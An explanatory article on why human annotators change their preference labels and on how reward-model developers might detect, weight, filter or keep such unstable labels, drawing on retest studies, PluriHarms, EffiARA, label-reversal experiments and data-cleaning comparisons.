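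Alternatively, the developer can estimate a score for each type of item. If the 500 repeats are split evenly between ten types, the standard error for each type is about 6 points. The scores help only if the items within a type are similar. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, average self-agreement differed by at most 11 points between the four tasks. Within a task, self-agreement varied between items with a standard deviation of 8 to 16 points, after allowing for sampling error. So knowing that an item is about sentiment does little to predict whether people will change their answer to it. Narrower types, such as greetings, may work better, but the developer will have fewer repeats for each.

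A developer could try to predict whether each label would change, instead of using broad groups. Annotators' confidence in their answers is a promising predictor. In *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* (Koriat, Undorf and colleagues, 2020), 57 people answered 132 true-or-false statements about themselves five times, over two sessions on different days. They repeated their first answer 83% of the time. Their confidence averaged 78 out of 100 on statements they answered the same way all five times and 65 on the rest, and all 57 people were more confident on average in the answers they kept.

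People also answered the stable statements faster, in 2.9 seconds on average compared with 3.3. But confidence seems to predict repetition better than speed does, based on Koriat and colleagues' statistical models. For an answer with an 83% chance of being repeated, 30 more points of confidence would raise the chance to about 92%, while an extra second of thought would lower it to about 81%. These results may not carry over to preference labels, because statements about oneself are easier to remember than chatbot responses.

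The evidence from preference labels is weaker. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested people, they repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, but the difference could easily be chance. The paper kept only the strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one side. It discarded the other 382 after retesting only 29 slight preferences.

Response times are free to collect. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) argues that faster choices indicate stronger preferences, citing psychological experiments and drift-diffusion models. In these models, a person accumulates evidence until it favours one option enough to decide, which takes less time when the preference is strong.

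In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried several clues to preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. They trained reward models to give larger score gaps to pairs with apparently stronger preferences, then tested the models on a separate benchmark. Response time was not a useful clue, even when they compared only times from the same annotator. They suggest the times were harder to interpret because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. Using stated strength improved the benchmark score by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance, while using agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3 points.

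Kaufmann and colleagues did not check whether any of these clues predicts that a person will give the same answer again. Agreement between people is also ambiguous evidence of stability, because four annotators with firm but opposite preferences may split evenly.

A trained reward model's confidence is a poor guide to which labels are unstable. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models produced similar score gaps between two responses whether annotators agreed or disagreed about which was better. This was true even of models trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

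### Estimating reliability without repeats

Several methods estimate reliability while training, from the labels alone. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight w, between 0 and 1:

P(recorded label) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the true preference points the same way as the label. A weight of 1 means that the label passes on the true preference, and 0 means that it records the opposite. At ½, the recorded label is equally likely to go either way, as with a tie.

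The data alone can't determine a separate weight for every label, so the method assumes that most labels are reliable and penalises departures from that assumption. As a result, only a minority of labels lose weight. This is reasonable if occasional mistakes are the main problem, but much less so for greetings if most people have no preference about them.

Other methods estimate one number per annotator. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the gap between two responses' scores by the annotator's trust level. If response A scores one point higher than response B, an annotator with a trust level of 1 chooses A 73% of the time. An annotator at 0 chooses A 50% of the time, and one at −1 does so 27% of the time, because an annotator with negative trust tends to report the opposite of the shared ranking. Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues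 also learn the scores and the annotators' reliability together in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026).

These methods need no repeats because they compare each annotator with a single set of scores shared by all annotators. For the same reason, an annotator with steady but unusual tastes will look unreliable, or even hostile. A retest can distinguish this annotator from one who is guessing.

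Developers can also use repeats to test any prediction of which labels are unstable. A developer with 500 repeats could use 400 to fit a model that predicts changed answers from the annotator's score, the type of content, stated strength and response time, then test it on the other 100. If a quarter of answers change, the 400 repeats contain about 100 changes. A common rule of thumb is to have ten changes per predictor, so this is enough for about ten predictors, but not for a separate estimate for every annotator on every topic.

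### Choosing what to do with a label

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or reducing the weight of non-attitudes, collecting constructed preferences more carefully, and fixing the task that produces artifacts. The developer usually knows the test results rather than the cause, so a practical rule has to start from those:

| Test result | Reasonable first step |
|---|---|
| An annotator scores near 50% on two rounds of repeats | Review their answers, then drop their labels |
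| An annotator favours one side of the screen | Include that lean in the model, or reduce their weight |
| Most people's answers to one type of content change at random | Drop that type or ask a simpler question |
| Answers change with the wording but not on a retest | Rewrite the question |
| One annotator gives two different answers to one pair | Record a tie or ask a third time |
| An unrepeated label resembles labels that often changed | Keep it with a lower weight |

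Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend reviewing flagged annotators and items before excluding them. If the developer keeps the original answers and records the reason for each decision, a later team can reverse that decision.

### Dropping and weighting

Dropping labels is simple, and developers already do it when annotators disagree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* excluded 22% of its samples as too uncertain to train on because the annotators disagreed and their overall preference came out at zero. For example, two people might slightly prefer one response while a third slightly prefers the other. But this rule also removes pairs on which annotators hold stable but different opinions.

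Weighting keeps doubtful labels but reduces their influence. The standard loss for one label, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) writes it, is

ℓ = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response)).

If the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores it one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total. To weight the labels, the developer minimises

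L = Σ wᵢ × ℓᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of label i. A weight of 0.5 halves a label's pull on the model, and a weight of 0 is the same as dropping it.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each annotator's labels by their reliability score. Raw retest agreement is a poor score for two-way choices because someone who guesses at everything scores about 0.5, so their labels would get two-thirds as much weight as those of someone who scores 0.75. Correcting for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, gives the guesser a weight of 0 and the other annotator a weight of 0.5.

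Developers can also base weights on the strength of each preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a loss with weights of 1, 3 and 10, so one label for a large difference counts as much as ten for a small one. The chance-corrected agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would suggest a ratio of only about 3 to 1 between strong and slight preferences, and that estimate is based on very few repeats. Apart from reliability, a developer might still want a higher ratio because mistakes about large differences do more harm.

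Giving biased labels less weight reduces the bias a model learns from them but does not remove it. If tired annotators tend to favour short responses, a model trained with their labels at half weight still learns some of that preference.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, introduced EffiARA, a method that combines retest agreement with agreement between people:

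reliability = λ × agreement with oneself + (1 − λ) × average agreement with others.

Dividing each result by the group's average gives weights that average 1. The formula can also count agreement with reliable colleagues more heavily, but the calculation must then be repeated until the weights stabilise.

Six students used it to label social media posts about the war in Ukraine as misinformation or not. Each student shared some posts with four of the others and labelled 120 posts again after two weeks. The plan needed 3,600 labels for 2,160 posts, 67% more than labelling each post once. The table gives the weights from each measure, with λ set to ½ for the combined weights.

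| Annotator | Agreement with others | Agreement with self | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.01 |

The two measures rank the six student annotators in almost opposite orders, with a correlation of about −0.95. Annotator 4 agreed least with the others but was the most consistent, which might mean a steady, unusual reading of the instructions. Annotator 5 showed the opposite pattern. Averaging the measures cancels most of these differences, so the largest combined weight is only 8% above the smallest. Cook and colleagues report a significant gain for one of the two models they trained, but their baseline also used a different label format. Six people are too few to show whether the two measures usually conflict, but when they do, a developer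 learns more by looking at them separately.

The scores can also be used to decide which annotators to replace. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on how Chinese news stories frame events, in which researchers replaced the least reliable annotator with a more reliable one. Average agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.396 to 0.465. Some of this rise was inevitable, because removing the person who agrees least with the others raises the average whether or not that person was wrong.

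### Asking again

If an annotator gives two different answers to the same pair, a third answer may show which one they prefer. An annotator who has a real preference and slips 20% of the time will give a third answer that matches it 80% of the time. But if the annotator is guessing, the third answer is another guess, and recording the majority would suggest a firmer preference than the annotator has. Asking again is therefore most useful when the annotator plausibly has a view, such as on which of two explanations is clearer.

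An "unsure" option lets people say that they have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering one, tracking how often people use it, and not penalising them for it. Indifference gives some useful information about the two responses. If 40 of the 100 people who judged the goldfish poems had no preference, an "unsure" option would let the developer see that nobody really preferred poem A. Even so, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely allow indifference, because it seems uninformative. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that when real ties exist but the task doesn't allow them, the reward model's estimates of how strong preferences are can be seriously wrong.

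Separate options for "about the same," which describes the responses, and "I can't judge," which describes the annotator, would be better than a single option. Annotators could pick either one just to finish quickly, so the developer should check that they don't do so on catch items with an obvious answer.

### Changing the task

If many people change their answers to the same kind of item, dropping labels or collecting more of them does not fix the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether a response is acceptable for greetings and other routine exchanges, and asking separate questions about qualities such as accuracy and clarity for complicated responses.

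Annotators can agree more when they score specific qualities before giving an overall preference. *DMoERM* (2024) describes a test on 200 pairs of creative texts. For half of the pairs, three annotators chose the better text directly. For the other half, they first scored five qualities, including readability and logic, and their overall preferences agreed more.

Better labelling tools can also make labels more consistent. *FARPLS* (2024) tested a system for comparing robot movements that showed people extra information about each movement and suggested a break when their labels became inconsistent. People using it had an average consistency score of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for people using a basic system, but they took longer.

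Neither experiment shows that the new labels were closer to what people really preferred. Scoring the same five qualities may lead annotators to adopt the designers' criteria, and information on the screen may direct their attention to whatever the tool measures. These effects are useful if the developer only wants annotators to apply the company's standard. A developer who wants to learn people's own preferences should also let some annotators choose without the list of qualities, then ask what mattered to them.

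## What filtering does to the data and the trained model

Dropping unstable labels changes the conclusions a dataset supports about people's views, and it may change the model trained on it. Researchers have measured the first effect in one dataset. No published trial appears to have compared reward models trained with and without a retest-based filter, and Ghafouri and colleagues call the benefit of such filtering an open question. The evidence on training therefore comes from related experiments.

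### Stricter verdicts in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators at the median of the inconsistency ratio, which is high for people who give very different ratings to prompts on the same theme. On a scale from 0 to 100, the more consistent half rated the prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65.

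The researchers then simulated a developer who can afford only five annotators per prompt. They repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with a rating of 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

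Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But Li and colleagues built PluriHarms with 150 prompts, and 17 flipped verdicts would be only 11.3% of them. Adding the counts from the two pools gives 28, or 18.67%, so the 18.6% is probably the combined figure, truncated rather than rounded. Ghafouri and colleagues don't state a denominator, and 17 out of 91 prompts would also fit if they left some out.

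If the headline figure combines the pools, it measures how often the two halves disagree, which is more often than a filter would change a verdict. The share of all annotators who call a prompt harmful is midway between the shares in two equal halves. So when the halves reach opposite verdicts, exactly one of them differs from the whole group, and the 17 and the 11 should refer to different prompts. The 13.2 points are also a gap between halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the average rating by half as much, about 6.6 points. It would change about 11% of verdicts.

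Dropping half the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, especially in this dataset, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of prompts to have intended harm levels between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 52 of 100 people call a prompt harmful, a random 50 of those 100 will often reach the opposite verdict. If the share of people who call a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the 150 prompts, keeping a random half of the annotators would flip about six verdicts. It would flip more if many prompts divided people about equally. The consistency filter's 17 flips should be compared with a figure like this.

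### Correcting a bias or adding one

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that ordinary averaging gives permissive, unstable judgments the same weight as consistent ones. If the consistent annotators are better judges of harm, filtering corrects a bias towards leniency. But Li and colleagues asked people to rate harm by their own values, so no set of correct ratings exists to show which half of the annotators is right.

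The correlation could also arise without any instability, because people who rate by topic alone get lower ratios than people who read each prompt closely. If those who rate by topic also tend to give whole topics high ratings, a filter that keeps them makes the dataset stricter and less sensitive to differences between prompts on the same topic.

Whatever the cause, the filter mostly removes people on one side of a disagreement. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.65 means that dropping the less consistent half removes about 73% of the more lenient annotators and 27% of the stricter ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal characteristics barely predict the ratio, so an audit of the panel's demographics could easily miss this. The remaining panel could keep about the same mix of ages, incomes and political affiliations but have noticeably different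 views on harm.

Comparing annotators' ratings with the harm levels that Li and colleagues intended for each prompt would partially check whom the filter keeps. It is probably keeping better judges if the more consistent half of annotators follows those levels more closely than the other half does, and people who rate by topic if that half follows them less closely. A more direct check would be to have annotators rate the same items again. If lenient annotators repeat their ratings as reliably as strict ones, removing them introduces a bias.

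### How a retest filter stretches score gaps

For two-way choices, we can work out what a retest filter should do to a reward model. Suppose annotators choose poem B over poem A with probability p each time, independently, and the developer keeps a pair of answers only if they match. The kept answers then favour B in the ratio p² to (1 − p)², and

ln(p² / (1 − p)²) = 2 × ln(p / (1 − p)).

The filter doubles every gap in Bradley-Terry scores. If annotators choose poem B 80% of the time, the original gap is 1.4. After filtering, 94% of the remaining answers favour B, which implies a gap of 2.8. The ranking of the poems stays the same, but the reward model becomes overconfident. A developer could correct this by halving the scores, though the factor is different if some annotators have firm preferences and others guess.

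The filter also removes more of the close comparisons, because it drops answers that don't match, and answers match less often when the choice is close. They match half the time when people are evenly torn, 68% when people choose one response 80% of the time, and about 90% when they choose it 95% of the time.

Training on both of an annotator's answers avoids these problems. When the answers contradict each other, the opposite labels pull the two responses' scores together, so the model learns that the pair is close, which is information the filter discards.

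### Training on reversed labels

Wu tested how much label noise a reward model can tolerate, using Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 training pairs. Wu reversed the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of pairs and trained two small models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on each version. Reversing about 16% of labels halved the smaller model's margin, which is the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses. The larger model's margin halved at about 33%.

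Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it picked the recorded winner, by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points, and reversing 50% lowered it by 17.4 points. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the model can only guess.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this difference. If a share s of labels is reversed, a response that people choose with probability p wins a share (1 − s)p + s(1 − p) of the recorded labels. For a response that people choose 90% of the time, reversing 10% of labels lowers its recorded share to 82%. The response still wins most comparisons, so accuracy is unaffected, but the gap between the two responses' scores falls from 2.2 to 1.5.

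A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, because a developer can rescale the scores. The changes in predicted winner matter more. After 10% of labels were reversed, the smaller model changed its predicted winner on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen between any two training runs. The models trained on noisier labels also relied more on length, whose correlation with the score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

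Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Choices by the model trained on half-reversed labels were no better than random picks, although its own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew. A developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working. Wu evaluated the choices with the reward model trained on the original labels and did not check them with people, so the test measured how far the choices departed from what that model scored highly.

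Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, selecting pairs by their margins. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal and changed the smaller model's predicted winner on 40% of test pairs. Reversing those on the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact and changed the predicted winner on 23%. Wu concludes that errors on close calls, where annotators are most likely to be unsure, do the most damage.

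This result is surprising. If people are almost evenly divided on a pair, the label is close to a coin flip, so reversing it should lose little information. Reversing the clearest labels should do more harm, because it teaches the model the opposite of what people plainly want. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before developers use the result to decide which labels to protect.

### Reversing labels and removing them

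An unstable label is usually less damaging than a reversed one. Someone who guesses picks the better response half the time, so a dataset in which a third of the labels are guesses is about as noisy as one in which a sixth are reversed. By this conversion, Wu's smaller model would lose half its margin when about 33% of labels were guesses, and the larger one when about 65% were. These guesses would be in addition to the noise already in the dataset, which Wu estimates at 10–15%.

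Wu's experiment kept the number of labels constant, but a filter reduces it, which can outweigh the benefit of removing guesses. When responses are close in quality, n labels of which a share g are guesses are worth roughly n(1 − g)² labels from people with real preferences. If 3,000 of 9,000 labels are guesses, the dataset is worth about 4,000 such labels. Removing exactly those 3,000 raises its value to 6,000, while removing 3,000 at random lowers it to about 2,700. Filtering out 3,000 labels breaks even if about 1,900 of them are guesses, so a filter only slightly better than chance at spotting guesses would make the reward model worse.

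### Better scores on an easier test

Filtering can raise a test score without improving the model. After the small retest described earlier, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 of 673 pairs on which people had expressed a strong preference. Its reward model predicted 72.8% of these preferences correctly, compared with 59.6% for the best general-purpose AI judge tested.

The comparison with the AI judge is fair, since both were tested on the same pairs. But the 72.8% doesn't measure how well the model would predict people's preferences in general. If it were right on 55% of the slight preferences, its accuracy on all 673 pairs would be about 63%. Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are selected, and in the paper the same model was 88.8% accurate on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident.

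A developer can filter the training data and still test on unfiltered data. Every model will score lower on the slight preferences because they are noisier, but they also account for much of how users will feel about the responses. Reporting separate scores for strong and slight preferences would show whether filtering had raised one score and lowered the other.

### Comparing ways to clean preference data

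Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets. Some methods use an AI judge or a set of reward models to find labels that look wrong, and others use features of the text, such as how complex the prompt is. None of them uses repeated answers. After cleaning the data, Yeh and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on it with direct preference optimization and scored the model's responses with a separate reward model.

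The most successful method used a committee of six public reward models. It flagged a pair if more than half of them scored the rejected response higher, then removed the pair or reversed its label. The table shows the average score of the trained model's responses.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Committee, flagged pairs removed | Committee, flagged labels reversed | Methods that beat no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
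| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 8 of 13 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3 of 13 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6 of 13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5 of 13 |

Cleaning lowered the average score in 30 of 52 cases across all methods and datasets. Where Yeh and Li tried both removing pairs and reversing their labels, removal did better in 16 of 20 comparisons. Cleaning looked better when they compared the models' responses directly, but that measure counts a tie as a success for the cleaned data.

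To see why removal worked better, they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as greetings, vague questions and requests to describe a product that gave no information about it. Reversing the label can't fix these pairs, because neither response is very good. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings on the same kind of content in PRISM, so a developer might remove some of this data by checking the prompts, without paying for a retest.

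Yeh and Li say the best share to remove is 20–30%, but their results show no single clear optimum. When one method removed the pairs with the smallest score gaps from UltraFeedback, results got steadily worse as the share rose from 10% to 40%, and were always below the uncleaned baseline. On HelpSteer2, removing 20% gave almost the same result as removing 40%. The committee's advantage also varied with the model. When Yeh and Li repeated the test with four other base models, the committee still improved every result on the Anthropic and PKU data, but only one of four on HelpSteer2.

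All these scores come from AI judges. The scoring model was not on the committee, but reward models may favor similar responses, so training on data selected by a committee could produce responses that another reward model scores highly. Yeh and Li compared their AI judge with people on 50 examples from one dataset and found good agreement. They acknowledge that without a set of correct labels, nobody can tell how many of the removed labels were correct.

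### Removing difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed the pairs that were hardest for models to learn. To find these, they trained a model on half the data, measured how badly it predicted the labels in the other half, and repeated this with different splits. Keeping only the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the trained models' win rates on a standard chatbot benchmark by 9–16%.

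They also tested whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. This is good evidence against widespread reversed labels, but it can't rule out guesses, because reversing a guessed label doesn't make it record a real preference.

A model with 3 billion parameters performed best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion performed best with 81%. If the difficult labels had all been guesses, the larger model should not have benefited from more of them, so at least some seem to contain distinctions that small models can't learn. A filter tuned on a small model could therefore remove labels that would help a larger one. The experiment used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge, so it provides little evidence about people who change their minds.

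Checking which responses the labels favour can be more useful than measuring how noisy the labels are. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users often voted against responses that refused harmful requests. Relabelling those examples improved a reward model's safety by 37% on a benchmark without reducing its overall performance. Those users might well have given the same answers on a retest, in which case a consistency filter would have kept their labels. A developer who relabels them is then overruling real preferences, which needs a different justification from removing guesses.

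### Keeping every label

Developers can instead keep all the labels and change the training method. If they know that a share ε of labels is reversed, they can replace the ordinary loss for each label with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε at 20%, this is 1.33 times the first loss minus 0.33 times the second. On average, the result equals the loss that the correct labels would have given. As ε approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero and the correction stops working, because labels that are pure guesses contain no information about the correct ones.

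This formula is the basis of robust DPO, one of eight training methods that Yeh and Li tried. On uncleaned data, it scored below ordinary direct preference optimization on all four datasets, though the settings may explain part of the gap. Removing the pairs that the committee flagged improved its results on all four, so cleaning was still useful with the robust method, at least in this comparison.

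A single error rate for the whole dataset is also unrealistic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a reversed label depend on the prompt and the two responses. But it assumes that every annotator starts with a preference that fits the Bradley-Terry model, and that distractions or deliberate tampering then reverse some of the labels. If nobody has a preference between two responses, the paper's model can represent that pair only as one with an error rate near 50%.

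Other methods estimate each annotator's reliability, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes the limits of giving each person one fixed score. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the correct labels and the annotators' reliability together, then uses the reliability estimates to weight each label in training. It reports better results, but the HelpSteer2 dataset doesn't identify annotators, so the method had to treat an answer's position in the list as an annotator. Nobody has tested the method on larger models.

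Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to better noise models, but argue that many of the errors follow the wording or the layout, so they don't cancel out as random errors do. They add that a model can only correct patterns its designers thought to include. The checks in earlier sections could reveal some of those patterns, such as each annotator's tendency to pick the response on one side of the screen.

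### Who and what a filter removes

A filter based on agreement with other annotators removes people who consistently hold minority views. Filtering by the consistency of each person's own labels should keep them, though it removes other people. *ARTICLE* (2024) therefore uses a language model to estimate self-consistency. On two datasets of offensive speech, this method identified reliable annotators while keeping people with unusual but coherent views.

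A filter that removes annotators who change their labels on a retest can remove people who are still learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), experts and non-experts identified techniques of social influence in texts and later labelled some of the texts again. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, experts agreed with their earlier labels at 0.51 on average and non-experts at 0.39. According to the study, perfect agreement would rule out any gain in competence. A strict retest filter would remove more of the non-experts without distinguishing those who were guessing from those who had improved.

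A stability filter may also favour people who secretly use AI, because a crowdworker who pastes every task into a chatbot could plausibly pass a retest more easily than one who thinks about it. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared how one expert reader and three families of language models divided Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven story roles. When the reader repeated the task months later, the segment boundaries were much the same but the labels differed, following a similar sequence of roles shifted by one step. The models were more stable. Shvets suggests treating very stable "human" labels as a possible sign of machine use, though one reader is too few to set a threshold.

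Filtering could also remove difficult content. In PluriHarms, people disagreed most about prompts with intermediate to high intended harm levels. Li and colleagues argue that safety datasets already contain too many clear-cut cases and too few of the ambiguous ones where systems are most likely to fail. If people's answers are also least stable on ambiguous prompts, a retest filter would worsen this imbalance.

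Finally, filters remove undecided people. Suppose 30 of 100 people firmly want a chatbot to sound neutral, 20 firmly want it to sound warm, and 50 don't mind. If those 50 guess and split evenly, the recorded vote is 55 to 45. Filtering out the guessers makes it 30 to 20, or 60% to 40%. The filtered figure correctly describes the people who care, but a developer who sees only that figure won't learn that half the users don't mind either way.

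### The case against deleting inconsistent answers

Health economists have had a similar argument. In a choice experiment, they might ask people to choose between two treatments that differ in cost, pain and waiting time. Some researchers deleted the answers of people who picked an option that was worse in one respect and better in none. In 2006 Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere warned that such "irrational" answers can reflect valid preferences, and that deleting them can bias the sample and reduce statistical power. They added that random utility models, which include the Bradley-Terry model, may be able to accommodate these answers because they already allow for people occasionally choosing the less attractive option.

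Mandy Ryan, Verity Watson and Vikki Entwistle supported the warning with a 2009 study in which people thought aloud as they chose. The standard tests classed some people as irrational even though their spoken reasoning made sense. For example, some preferred a more expensive medical test because they assumed it was better. An annotator might similarly mark down a response with detailed references because they suspect the chatbot invented them.

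Lancsar and Louviere's warning applies less directly to retests. They criticised tests that, like catch items, compare a person's choice with the option the researcher considers better. A retest compares the choice only with the same person's earlier one, so it relies less on the researcher's assumptions. Even so, under random utility models, people with real preferences will fail some retests, particularly when they value the two options almost equally.

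Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of the random utility argument, since they allow training on weak preferences. But they object that random utility models can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a choice that follows the wording or order of the responses. The second part of the objection is stronger. Random guesses mostly shrink the gaps between scores, but if many annotators favour the longer response whenever they are unsure, keeping all their labels trains the model to favour length.

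A choice experiment estimates what a population wants, so excluding part of that population defeats its purpose. The same is true of labels meant to represent the public. Ghafouri and colleagues think exclusion works best when the problems come from identifiable annotators or items, because otherwise it may discard valid answers along with the noise.

A developer who is unsure about a filter can train three reward models: one on all the labels, one on the filtered labels, and one on a random subset the same size as the filtered set. People who didn't do the original labelling can then judge new pairs on which the filtered and random-subset models choose different winners. That would test the filter where it makes a difference, without assuming that the consistent annotators were right.
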